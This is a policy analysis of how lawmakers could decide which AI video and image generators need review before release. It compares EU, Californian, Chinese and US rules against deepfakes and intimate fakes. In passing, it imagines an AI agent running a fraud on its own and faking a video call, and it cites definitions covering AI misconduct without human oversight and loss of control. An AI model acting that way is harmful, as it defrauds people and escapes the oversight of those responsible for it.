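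The larger problem is that such a test has a ceiling. People often do no better than chance at spotting deepfakes, so nearly every good new generator, including open-weight ones, might already qualify. The test would then be expensive and do little more than list the good video generators. Hacking tests can better distinguish between models because software flaws vary so much in difficulty.

A relative test would cover only models that match the best available. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities this way, and the European Commission says the standard will rise as models improve. For video generators, the result would depend on which models they are compared with. A comparison with other video generators would always cover at least the best one, while a comparison with the best models of every kind might never cover a video generator that cannot write text. Either version could miss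 older tools that remain popular for sexual content, such as Stable Video Diffusion.

Scores also depend on how hard the examiner tries. Wiedemer and colleagues found that prompt wording alone changed Veo 3's success rate on one set of symmetry puzzles by 64 percentage points. Filters can distort a score too. To test whether ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 could track people's joints as they moved, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, had to blur the faces in their clips because the service's filter refused the originals.

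An examiner who tested only the public version would be measuring both the model and its filters. A developer could tighten the filters for the test and loosen them afterwards. Testing an unfiltered version would prevent that. But a developer could still release a model that draws faces slightly wrong and fix the flaw in an update a month later, so a capability rule would need to cover updates as well as launches.

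### Could "catastrophic risk" be the trigger?

A drafter might reuse the definition of catastrophic risk in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It has the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act's definition: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Both definitions cover harm that results from help with weapons, misconduct without human oversight, or loss of control. The misconduct must be a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

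Compute and generality, not the definition, determine which models SB 53 covers. Large developers then have to assess their models for catastrophic risk.

As a trigger for review, SB 53's standard would exclude nearly everything that critics of consumer generators complain about. Even a forged declaration of war that led to more than 50 deaths would not count, because a person would have requested the clip. The closest match is probably an AI agent that runs a fraud by itself and fakes a video call from the victim's boss. The standard expressly includes theft by false pretence, but the loss would have to exceed $1 billion, and the agent would have carried out most of the fraud, with the video generator as one of its tools.

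### Is a video generator a general-purpose model?

SB 53 applies only to a "foundation model", which it defines by the same three conditions as the FRONTIER Act. The model must be trained on broad data, be "designed for generality of output", and be adaptable to many distinct tasks. A leading video generator almost certainly meets the training data condition.

The second depends on what "output" means. If it means kinds of output, such as text, code and pictures, a model that only makes video fails. If it means content, a tool designed to show anything a user can describe arguably passes. The first reading seems more natural, but the EU has taken an approach closer to the second on a similar question. The Commission accepts that image and video models usually have a narrower range of abilities than language models, but still treats them as potentially general-purpose because flexible visual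 output can serve many distinct tasks.

The best evidence on the third condition comes from Google DeepMind. Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, then checked whether the resulting clip carried out the task. They tried 62 kinds of task twelve times each, including outlining objects, removing backgrounds and showing how things float, and measured seven more systematically. They analysed 18,384 clips in all. They say Google had not trained Veo 3 for these tasks, except for removing noise from images.

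Given ten attempts at each maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released a few months earlier. Veo 3 scored 0.77 at tracing edges in photographs, against 0.90 for the best specialised model. It scored 0.74 at separating the objects in a picture, about the same as Google's image editor Nano Banana.

These results are impressive, but ten attempts is generous, and the researchers, who work for the company that makes Veo, judged success on the 62 tasks themselves. They found that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot-navigation task from the picture, so the prompt rewriter probably does not explain those results.

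Later work provides similar evidence, with limits. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) describes a separate project in which video models outlined anatomical structures in CT scans. Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested whether Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5 could learn a task from examples in the prompt, as language models do. One test used a colour-scrambling rule invented for the study, so it could not have been in either model's training data. When the prompt described the rule only in words, Omni's output was no more accurate than the unaltered picture. In the still-image version, one worked example reduced Omni's errors in 31 of 32 prompt formats, and four examples worked better than one in 28 of them.

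The gains were less consistent on reasoning. Across 50 visual reasoning tasks, five examples helped so little that the improvement could have been chance. Extra examples sometimes made the results worse because the models mixed up elements from different examples. Both models still performed worse than specialised systems. But two companies developed them independently, so the ability to learn from examples is probably not specific to Google's training.

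This is fairly strong evidence that leading video models can adapt to many distinct visual tasks, which would satisfy SB 53's third condition. It is much weaker evidence for the second. The 2025 paper's central claim is that Veo 3 could do things nobody had trained it to do, and a company's lawyers could argue that the model was not "designed for" abilities nobody planned.

Google released Veo 3 in July 2025, and the paper appeared in September. An official who classified the model by its known uses at launch would have called it a film tool, then had to reconsider two months later, although the model had not changed.

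Although none of the papers makes this argument, supporters of wider review could use these findings to argue that if developers do not know everything a model can do, someone should examine it before its public release. That is a reasonable case for examining a highly general model, but it gives little reason to expect anything dangerous in these generators. The unexpected abilities found so far involve mazes, depth and moving bodies, not breaking into computers. Skill at mazes also does not show whether a product will generate fake nude images of a classmate.

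Generality is close to the wrong measure for intimate fakes, because an undressing app is about as narrow as a generator can be. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained only to fill in damaged or missing parts of images is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. An undressing tool can work the same way, by erasing the clothes and filling in the gap. A generality criterion could therefore exempt a tool with no legitimate uses while covering Veo, which has thousands.

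A developer near the line could also make its model look narrower. It could describe the model as a film tool in every document, which would help under a test based on the model's intended purpose. It could sell separate versions for animation, advertising and editing. Or it could leave the reasoning to a language model that plans each scene and sends instructions to the generator. Google already uses a language model to process prompts before they reach Veo and lists Veo among its specialised models, so it could argue that Veo is narrow without changing the product.

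## Drawing the line by the product: reach, function and manner of release

A regulator who cannot easily classify Veo by its training could classify it by the product Google sells. The classification can be based on how many people use the product (reach), what it lets them do (function), how they access it (manner of release) or how large the company is. Lawmakers have used all four criteria to decide who has legal duties. China uses reach and function to decide which services need a security assessment.

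### California's million-user line

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally covered makers of generative AI systems that were available in the state and had "over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users." They had to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems made, and offer a free tool for detecting it. Violations can cost up to $5,000 each, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026). The law does not require anyone to examine a product before launch.

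The law took effect on 2 August 2026. Fifty-nine days later, on 30 September, the governor signed SB 1000, which immediately removed the million-user threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains.

Hardly anyone seems to have wanted to keep the threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis of the bill, *SB 1000* (2026), lists no opponents. One advocacy group argued that everyone who makes a generative system should be responsible for marking its output. TechNet, an industry group, asked for an exemption for business customers but did not defend the threshold in the parts of its letter that the committee excerpted.

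A hidden mark is fairly cheap to add, so there was little reason to excuse small companies. Review costs more per product, which makes the case for a threshold stronger. But a threshold would miss many of the worst tools. The same committee analysis cites 200 million visits to undressing sites in the first half of 2024, a figure from San Francisco's lawsuit against 16 of them. That is about two million visits per site each month, and the number of visitors would be lower because some people return. In 2025, Indicator found that 85 such sites had 18.5 million monthly visitors in total, an average of about 218,000 each. Most of the sites probably had well under a million.

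User numbers are also a poor measure of how people use a product. Suppose a popular video app has ten million users and one in a thousand makes one intimate fake a month, which adds up to 10,000 fakes. An undressing site with 50,000 users who each make three a month would produce 150,000.

### Counting users before there are any

California's duties applied to systems that already had an audience, so the state never had to predict one. A review before launch would need some other method.

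The simplest way to estimate a product's reach before release is to ask the developer for a forecast. Companies would have a reason to guess low, and even honest guesses could be far off. OpenAI limited Sora 2 to people with invitations, but its app still reached a million downloads within days.

A regulator could instead count the people who already use the product to which a company is adding the generator. This would work well for Grok's image editor, which xAI added to a social network with hundreds of millions of users, and for Seedance in CapCut, but it would miss a new app from a new company.

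A third method is to cap access before review. A developer could launch to, say, 100,000 accounts without review, but would need one before admitting more. This avoids forecasting. The company controls how many accounts it opens, and an inspector could check the number against its records. No named party seems to have proposed a cap for image tools. Its main weakness is that a small number of users can still do a lot of harm, as nine did on X.

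Regulators can also wait until a product is popular. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must publish their user numbers at least every six months. Once the Commission designates a platform for having 45 million monthly users in the EU, the platform has four months to meet stricter duties. That timetable would have been far too slow for Grok's image editor, though it may suit an audit of a social network.

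### China's filing system

Since August 2023, China has reviewed generative AI services before the public can use them. Its Interim Measures for generative AI require a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". The phrase sets no minimum number of users, and in practice officials apply it to most chatbots and image or video generators open to the Chinese public. A company that uses a model only internally, or offers it only abroad, does not have to file under these rules.

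The process has three main steps:

1. The company tests its training data and outputs against a technical standard and writes up the results.
2. It submits these to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, along with access to the service. Officials run their own tests.
3. The CAC's national office reviews the file again. If it is satisfied, it publishes the service's name and filing number.

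The 2024 version of China's standard lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of those questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

The list of risks is much harder to recommend. It begins with violations of "core socialist values", which include subverting state power and damaging the national image. The standard also covers discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of people's rights, but a company that only protects people's likenesses would not pass. An American version with similar political tests would fail on free-speech grounds.

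The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, and the total passed 600 in the autumn of 2025. The 2025 pace is roughly 300 reviews a year, which would require 150 examiners under the staffing assumptions given earlier. China may need fewer because companies do much of the testing themselves. It also has a lighter process for apps built on a model that has already been through filing, whose developers register them with the provincial office. They had registered 105 apps by the end of 2024. An American agency could adopt the same process to avoid examining every start-up that uses another company's model.

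The length of the review is harder to establish. The rules for the related algorithm filing give officials 30 working days once the documents are complete, but the full process for a generative service often takes longer. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Hangzhou AI company who said its service failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, then passed on the second attempt after months.

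Chinese companies have made four of the eight top-rated video models on Arena despite these delays, though they can launch abroad without waiting for a domestic filing. The system also did not stop Seedance 2.0 from generating Tom Cruise's likeness. China's experience is therefore good evidence that a government can process hundreds of services offered to the public each year, but there is little evidence that doing so protects people's likenesses.

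### What a product lets people do

A function criterion covers any product that lets users do a particular thing. Unlike a user count, it can be applied before launch, because the developer knows what features the product will have.

China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require a security assessment for tools that generate or edit faces or voices. The company can do the assessment itself or hire a professional firm. A service that lets users edit someone's face or voice must also prompt them to tell that person and get separate consent.

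Four functions account for most of the harm that critics describe:

| Function | Harm it makes easier | Harmless products it would also cover |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a real person named in the prompt | Political fakes, insults to celebrities and the dead | Satire, historical films |
| Accepting a photograph of a person | Fakes of private people | Nearly every modern photo editor |
| Copying a voice from a recording | Impersonation fraud | Dubbing, speech aids |
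| Making nude or sexual images | NCII, if the person is real | Medical pictures, art, lawful adult material |

Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that some people with conditions such as ALS speak through AI voice tools. Labeling that speech as synthetic would misdescribe their own words and could reveal a disability. Until 2029, the final law exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology.

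A rule based on either function alone would cover too many products, but one that required both photo uploads and nudity would come close to describing an undressing tool. Most companies would deny that their products can generate nudity, since their filters are supposed to block it, so an agency would have to test a product to find out whether the rule applied. A better rule would use photo uploads as the trigger for review and have the tester check for nudity first. A product that passes could finish the review in days.

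### The EU's marking duties

The EU's AI Act bases one duty on a very broad function. Under Article 50(2), anyone who provides a system that generates synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it, regardless of company size or training compute. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems released from that date, and older systems had until 2 December to comply, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains.

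California timed its law to take effect alongside the EU's. Marking helps people tell whether footage of an explosion is real, provided the mark survives. According to the committee analysis of SB 1000, a screenshot or file compression can remove a watermark fairly easily. Someone can also run a genuine photograph through a generator that adds a mark and changes nothing else, then dismiss the photograph as fake.

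A mark does much less for someone shown in an intimate fake, because the picture can humiliate her even if everyone knows that AI made it. Checking that a product marks its output would add little work to any review, but it would be a poor reason to require a review, since an official can run the same check after launch by downloading a few clips.

### The EU's ban on undressing tools

The EU has gone further on intimate fakes. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited companies from offering AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. The Act also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 included neither ban. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a version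 the following spring, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to systems whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also applies to systems that lack adequate safeguards if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.

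An undressing site falls under the first part, and adding a filter would not change that. If it claimed to serve only people who want nude pictures of themselves, it would need a reliable way to collect and prove their consent. A general video generator that accepts photographs falls under the second part if its safeguards are inadequate. The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. Such safeguards might include cleaning the training data, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports.

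This is close to what the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) had asked for in April. It wanted the law to leave most image generators alone and ban those that allow such fakes without reasonable safeguards. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, gave Euronews (2026) a practical reason for targeting companies: "We cannot enforce human behaviour here."

However, the ban excludes partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts, so it would not cover many of the bikini images that made Grok notorious.

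The EU in effect requires companies to review themselves. Providers must assess foreseeable misuse before they release a product, according to Euronews, but no official has to approve the result. If they get it wrong, they face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Congress could adopt the foreseeability test but require providers to show a tester their safeguards before launching any product that could foreseeably and repeatedly make intimate fakes. That would cover most generators that accept photographs, but not a tool that only animates cartoons.

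Enforcement has started slowly. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing sites a day after the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge the law, but splitting enforcement between EU and national authorities may also cause trouble. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built into the largest platforms, such as Grok on X, and systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A national authority normally supervises a small undressing app built on someone else's model. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament complained in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban.

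### Why company size misses abusive tools

Lawmakers often use revenue thresholds to avoid burdening small companies. California's SB 53, for example, requires more detailed disclosures from frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year (Bloomberg Law, *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements*, 2025). Revenue is easy to audit, and companies that earn that much can afford lawyers and testers.

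Undressing sites earn far too little to meet a $500 million test. Indicator estimated that the 85 sites it studied might together make up to $36 million a year, or an average of about $420,000 each. A threshold low enough to include a typical site would also include thousands of ordinary small businesses.

A company's size can weaken a law's effect even when it does not decide who is covered. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized company is the lower, not the higher, of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. An undressing site with a turnover of €1 million therefore faces a fine of at most €70,000, which it might earn back in a month.

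A revenue test covers Google, OpenAI and ByteDance, whose products reach the most people. Congress could make their reviews more thorough and charge small developers less, without exempting any developer whose product accepts photographs of people. An honest start-up could then afford to comply.

### How the product reaches its users

The same generator can be easy or impossible to correct after launch, depending on how its developer releases it.

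| Manner of release | What the developer can see | What it can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation only | Who the users are and what they request | Fix it before most people have access |
| Paid interface | Payment details, and requests sent directly to it | Block an account or change the filters |
| Mass-market app | Requests, often from people with throwaway accounts | Change the filters, after many people have used the product |
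| Open weights | Almost nothing after the download | Publish a safer version and hope people switch |

Invitation-only release partly substitutes for review. If one user in a thousand runs into a serious flaw each week, a launch to 10,000 people should produce about ten cases in the first week. The developer can then fix the flaw before admitting the public. But invited users may behave better than the public, so some problems will appear only after the public joins. A company can also treat the invitation stage as marketing and open access to everyone on a fixed date, whatever it has learned.

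A paid interface discourages casual abuse and leaves a record, but a developer that sells access to other businesses may not know who their customers are, even though those customers make the requests. ByteDance's sales of Seedance through outside firms raise this problem, and SB 1000 addresses a version of it. If a developer knows that a licensee has altered a system so that it no longer complies with California's marking rules, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. However, developers do not have to monitor their licensees, so a developer that does not check for violations may never have to act.

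The case for checking a model before release is strongest for open weights, but the federal programme exempts them. Under the EU's ban, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on the release strategy, so an open-source developer may have to do less after launch. That is fair, since the developer can't control copies of the model.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) added duties for websites that host downloadable models. A host can remove a model from its site even when the developer is anonymous or abroad, although it cannot delete existing copies elsewhere. A similar federal rule could require hosts to list a video model only if it had been reviewed. That would inconvenience academics, and people could still share files privately, but it would make the most dangerous versions harder for a teenager to find.

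### Which changes should bring a product back?

Grok's editor and Sora's photo animation were both added after the original products launched, so a product criterion has to cover changes as well as launches. China's 2018 rules on internet services that can influence public opinion provide a fairly complete set of triggers. A service needs a new security assessment if it adds relevant functions, if new technology significantly changes what it does, if its user base grows enough to change its influence, or if illegal content spreads on it. The third trigger avoids the need to forecast an audience, though officials must decide how much growth is enough.

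Western laws are less helpful here. The EU's AI Act exempts some systems already on the market when its rules for "high-risk" uses begin, unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Consumer generators are not normally high-risk under the Act, and that test would be hard to apply to them anyway. Allowing photo uploads, for example, might barely alter a generator's design, yet it changes who can be harmed.

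A rule for generators could list the changes instead. The judgements below are a reconstruction, since no named party has published such a list.

| Change | Example | New review? |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of input | OpenAI letting Sora users animate photographs of family and friends | Yes, for likeness |
| Generator added to a large existing service | Grok's image editor on X | Yes |
| Looser content rules | xAI allowing sexual content in Grok's video tool | Yes |
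| New seller with its own filters | Seedance through Higgsfield.ai | Yes, but only of the seller's system |
| New model behind the same product | Gemini Omni 1.1 to 1.2 | Repeat the earlier tests |
| Parameters made public | A hosted model becoming open-weight | Yes, including tests after fine-tuning |
| Lower price | Google's 30% cut for Omni | No, unless a user cap applies |
| Tighter filters | X's restrictions in January 2026 | No |

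The last row matters because a company that discovers abuse on a Saturday should not have to wait for an official before blocking it. But companies adjust filters constantly, and a change that tightens one category can loosen another. An agency could keep a fixed set of test prompts and require a full review if the share of harmful output that gets through rises by a set amount. That amount cannot be very small, because if a filter misses 1.6% of 3,000 prompts, chance alone could make two such tests differ by about 0.6 of a percentage point. A one-point trigger would be workable, but at a tenth of a point, random variation alone would send companies back to the agency.

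Most of the triggers also depend on companies reporting their own changes. An unreported photo-upload feature would probably not stay secret for long, because the company would want customers to use it. Looser filters are easier to hide, so the agency would need the right to rerun its tests without warning, using ordinary accounts.

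## Four ways to set the scope, tested on the same six cases

A rule that sends a product for review also has to settle who does the reviewing, how long the product waits, and what happens to products nobody reviews. Four designs cover most of the realistic combinations:

- Frontier only: security agencies review the most capable general-purpose models and nothing else.
- One programme: the same agencies also review consumer generators.
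- Two tracks: security agencies review frontier models, and a civilian agency or accredited laboratories check generators against published standards.
- Liability: frontier review continues, nobody reviews generators before release, and their makers pay for harm afterwards.

Only the "one programme" design would change the current examiners' job. The other three leave frontier review unchanged and differ in how they treat everything else.

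### Frontier only

The executive order is a voluntary version of this design, and Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has introduced a bill for a compulsory one. The bill would require a developer to give the NSA a frontier model's parameters and details of how it runs at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A company that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available.

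The NSA could not block the release or order a fix. It would share guidance, which the developer could ignore. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes this as a compulsory check that stops short of licensing. Coverage depends on a model's abilities, not its training compute, and the bill also covers systems that combine several models. A video generator combined with a strong language model might qualify, but only if the combined system had the abilities the bill lists.

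Supporters of a narrow programme can still want action on other harms. The Center for American Progress, for example, wants a statute for frontier models and lists bans on the most harmful uses of AI as a separate job for Congress.

Neither job is close to done. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill with a different title, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz's objection was enough to stop it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Wider bipartisan talks had already stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

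### One programme

No named party seems to have proposed including video apps in the federal programme. The nearest plan is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. It proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The government would supervise the body, and industry would provide most of its funding. Developers would at first volunteer their models for up to 30 days of review. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

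Hassabis's plan is wider than the current programme because it could cover open and foreign models, and its tests could check that a model's images carry a digital watermark. But it exempts every model below the frontier, so the watermark check would apply to something like Gemini Omni and not to an undressing app. His company makes both Omni and Veo, and Veo might well be exempt. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body of this kind by mid-September.

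Hawley and Blumenthal's bill could also cover video generators, though few would cross its compute threshold. Making an open-source system available would count as deployment, and violations would carry a penalty of $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would need Congress's approval by joint resolution to take effect, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That is a sensible protection against officials quietly expanding the programme, and it means Congress would have to decide to include video apps.

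A civilian agency, rather than the NSA, could run a single programme. OpenAI has proposed strengthening CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, as the government's main evaluator of frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI did not propose that CAISI test video apps, but a civilian agency could hire people who understand harassment and fraud more easily than the NSA could.

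### Two tracks

The FRONTIER Act divides the work between the federal government and the states, not between two federal reviewers. The federal government would handle catastrophic risk from frontier models. States would keep their rules on the use of AI and, according to the summary by Rep. Trahan's office, their laws protecting minors.

The federal half has tiers. Any developer that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish reports about it. A developer that also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years needs a safety framework and an annual audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending must also retain a licensed private assessor with continuous access to its records. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, puts about five companies in that top tier.

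Those assessors are the most useful part of the bill for anyone designing a track for generators. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its tests and methods for approval. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would require the Commerce Department to revoke the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then restrict the model.

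Liu's paper for the Federation of American Scientists similarly separates testing from deciding. It follows the example of FedRAMP, the federal scheme in which outside assessors examine cloud services and government officials authorise them. Liu applies this approach only to cyber testing.

A second track for consumer generators is therefore a reconstruction. The Federal Trade Commission could accredit laboratories and publish the test categories and permitted error rates. Any public product that accepts photographs of people would need a test, which should take about a week.

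A laboratory that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities. The FRONTIER Act bars financial ties between large developers and their auditors, other than payment for the audit, but the developer still picks the auditor. For generators, the agency could assign the laboratory and repeat a sample of the tests.

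In September, Google, OpenAI, xAI and three others also signed a voluntary White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Voluntary audits might help a company that wants to find its flaws, but they would probably have done little about Grok's editor, because its flaw was obvious to anyone who used it.

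### Liability

The closest Congress came to this design was a Senate draft that also included the opposite approach. Negotiators wanted AI companies to have a legal duty of care and the government to be able to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Depending on the wording, it could have replaced Minnesota's penalty for nudification tools with a general duty that courts would take years to interpret.

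A liability law for generators would have to be more specific. It could make companies pay for intimate fakes they should have foreseen and could reasonably have prevented. None of the main federal bills on deepfakes clearly does this.

### The six cases

The results in the table depend on some assumptions. Frontier review takes up to 30 days and exempts open models, as it does now. Review of generators also takes up to 30 days under "one programme", but a week under "two tracks". Both options include open-weight generators and cover risky new features as well as launches. "Liability" includes the specific duty just described. The video app accepts photographs of people, and the studio's tool is open only to its own staff.

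| Case | Frontier only | One programme | Two tracks | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed coding model | Hacking skill caught | Hacking skill caught, but the model may queue behind video apps | Hacking skill caught | Hacking skill caught |
| Frontier multimodal model that makes video | Hacking skill caught, fake nudes missed; video waits for the hacking test | Both caught in one review | Both caught, with no extra delay if the tests run together | Hacking skill caught; company pays for fake nudes |
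| Mass-market video app | Missed | Caught, after a month | Caught, after a week | Not checked; company pays afterwards |
| Open-weight video model from a small laboratory | Missed | Caught if the laboratory submits it, but a month may be unaffordable | Caught if the laboratory submits it | Mostly missed, because the laboratory may have no money to pay |
| Film studio's internal tool | No review, no delay | Needlessly delayed if the rule covers every video model | No review, no delay | No review; actors rely on contracts |
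| Update that lets users edit strangers' photographs | Missed | Caught, after a month | Caught, after a week | Not stopped, unless fear of claims makes the company hold back |

Two tracks does best overall, but partly because its generator test is listed in the table as taking a week instead of a month. A single programme with a one-week test for generators would match it in most rows. The remaining difference is that, under a single programme, security officials would use classified methods to decide which pictures a tool may make.

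Of the six cases, the multimodal model most favours a single programme. An AI agent might write a convincing email, clone a voice and fake a video call as part of one fraud. A team that sees the whole model could test that combination, whereas two separate teams might each assume the other had tested it. A two-track system would need to require the teams to share results, at least for models they both examine.

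Every design does badly on the open-weight model. Wright (2026), in *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump's Safety Theater Makes No Sense*, suggests that the administration exempts open models because it expects developers to fix the flaws as the models spread. That can work for an ordinary bug, but many of the people who alter video models want sexual content, so these models may become more harmful as they spread. Covering open models in law is easy enough, as Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of deployment shows, but getting a small foreign laboratory to obey is much harder. A requirement on the websites that host the files would probably achieve more than fining the laboratory.

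The studio's tool tests whether a rule reaches too far. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, the Brennan Center's Amos Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models. That is persuasive for a frontier developer whose unreleased coding agents can reach the internet, since they could do damage well beyond the company. But a studio's video tool mainly threatens the actors whose faces go into it, and they have contracts and, in many cases, a union to protect them.

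Under the FRONTIER Act, making a model available to a third party for use counts as deploying it. If a rule for generators borrowed that definition, a studio that shared its tool with an outside effects company would need a review. "Open to the public" is a better test because it would exempt that studio but still apply if the studio later sold the tool as an app.

The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write criteria for which changes to a model require a new report, but the photo-editing update would not require one because it has no bearing on catastrophic risk. A law for generators could keep this procedure but require a new report when a feature makes intimate fakes of real people easier to produce.

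### When review is worth its cost

Catching a problem does not by itself justify a review, because every harmless product in the same category has to wait as well. Review pays when

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the review prevents a harm, H is the size of that harm in money, and C is the cost of delay plus the cost of testing. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar comparison. Its assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

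Take the photo-editing update, on a large service. All the figures in this example are illustrative:

- One such update in 20 has a serious flaw, and a review would get four out of five of those flaws fixed. So p = 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04.
- A flawed update would lead to 100,000 intimate fakes of real people before the company withdrew it. If each does $1,000 of harm, H is $100 million.
- Each day of delay costs the company and its users $200,000 in total, and the test costs $50,000.

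The expected benefit of the review is 0.04 × $100 million, or $4 million. Whether that is enough depends on the wait.

| Delay | Where the figure comes from | Total cost | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | A quick laboratory test | $1.45 million | Yes |
| 12 days | GPT-5.6's limited preview, 26 June to 8 July | $2.45 million | Yes |
| 30 days | The executive order's maximum for government access | $6.05 million | No |
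| 90 days | An earlier draft of the order | $18.05 million | No |

On these figures, the cost of review exceeds its benefit after just under 20 days. The same test of the feature is therefore worthwhile under two tracks but wasteful under one programme. Even 30 days may be too low for the current programme, given the partner stage that follows, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. But $200,000 a day may be too high, since many customers would use the feature a little later.

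The cost of testing hardly matters. If the test cost ten times as much, a one-week review would still pay.

The value placed on each fake matters most, because reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of several hundred. At $300 per fake, the benefit falls to $1.2 million, less than the cost of even a one-week review. At $150,000, the DEFIANCE Act's figure for damages, the benefit would be $600 million, easily more than the cost of a 90-day review. Legislators can set damages above the actual harm to deter people, so $150,000 is probably too high for an average case. But $300 seems very low for a picture that a victim may never be able to remove.

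The result also depends on which products the rule covers. Suppose it included tools that only animate cartoons, and one in 1,000 of those had a comparable flaw. The expected benefit of reviewing each tool would be $80,000, far below the $1.45 million cost of a one-week review. A rule that covered every generator would include many such tools along with the few products that need checking, which is a good reason to make photo uploads the trigger for review.

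Supporters of liability can challenge the estimate of p. If fear of lawsuits led companies to fix half of the flawed updates themselves, the benefit of review would fall to $2 million, which is still more than a one-week test would cost. If they fixed two-thirds, the benefit would fall to about $1.3 million, which is less than the test would cost. The choice between a quick review and liability depends largely on how well liability works, and there is little evidence on that yet. Minnesota's law was in force for two months before a court blocked it, and the EU's ban is three days old.
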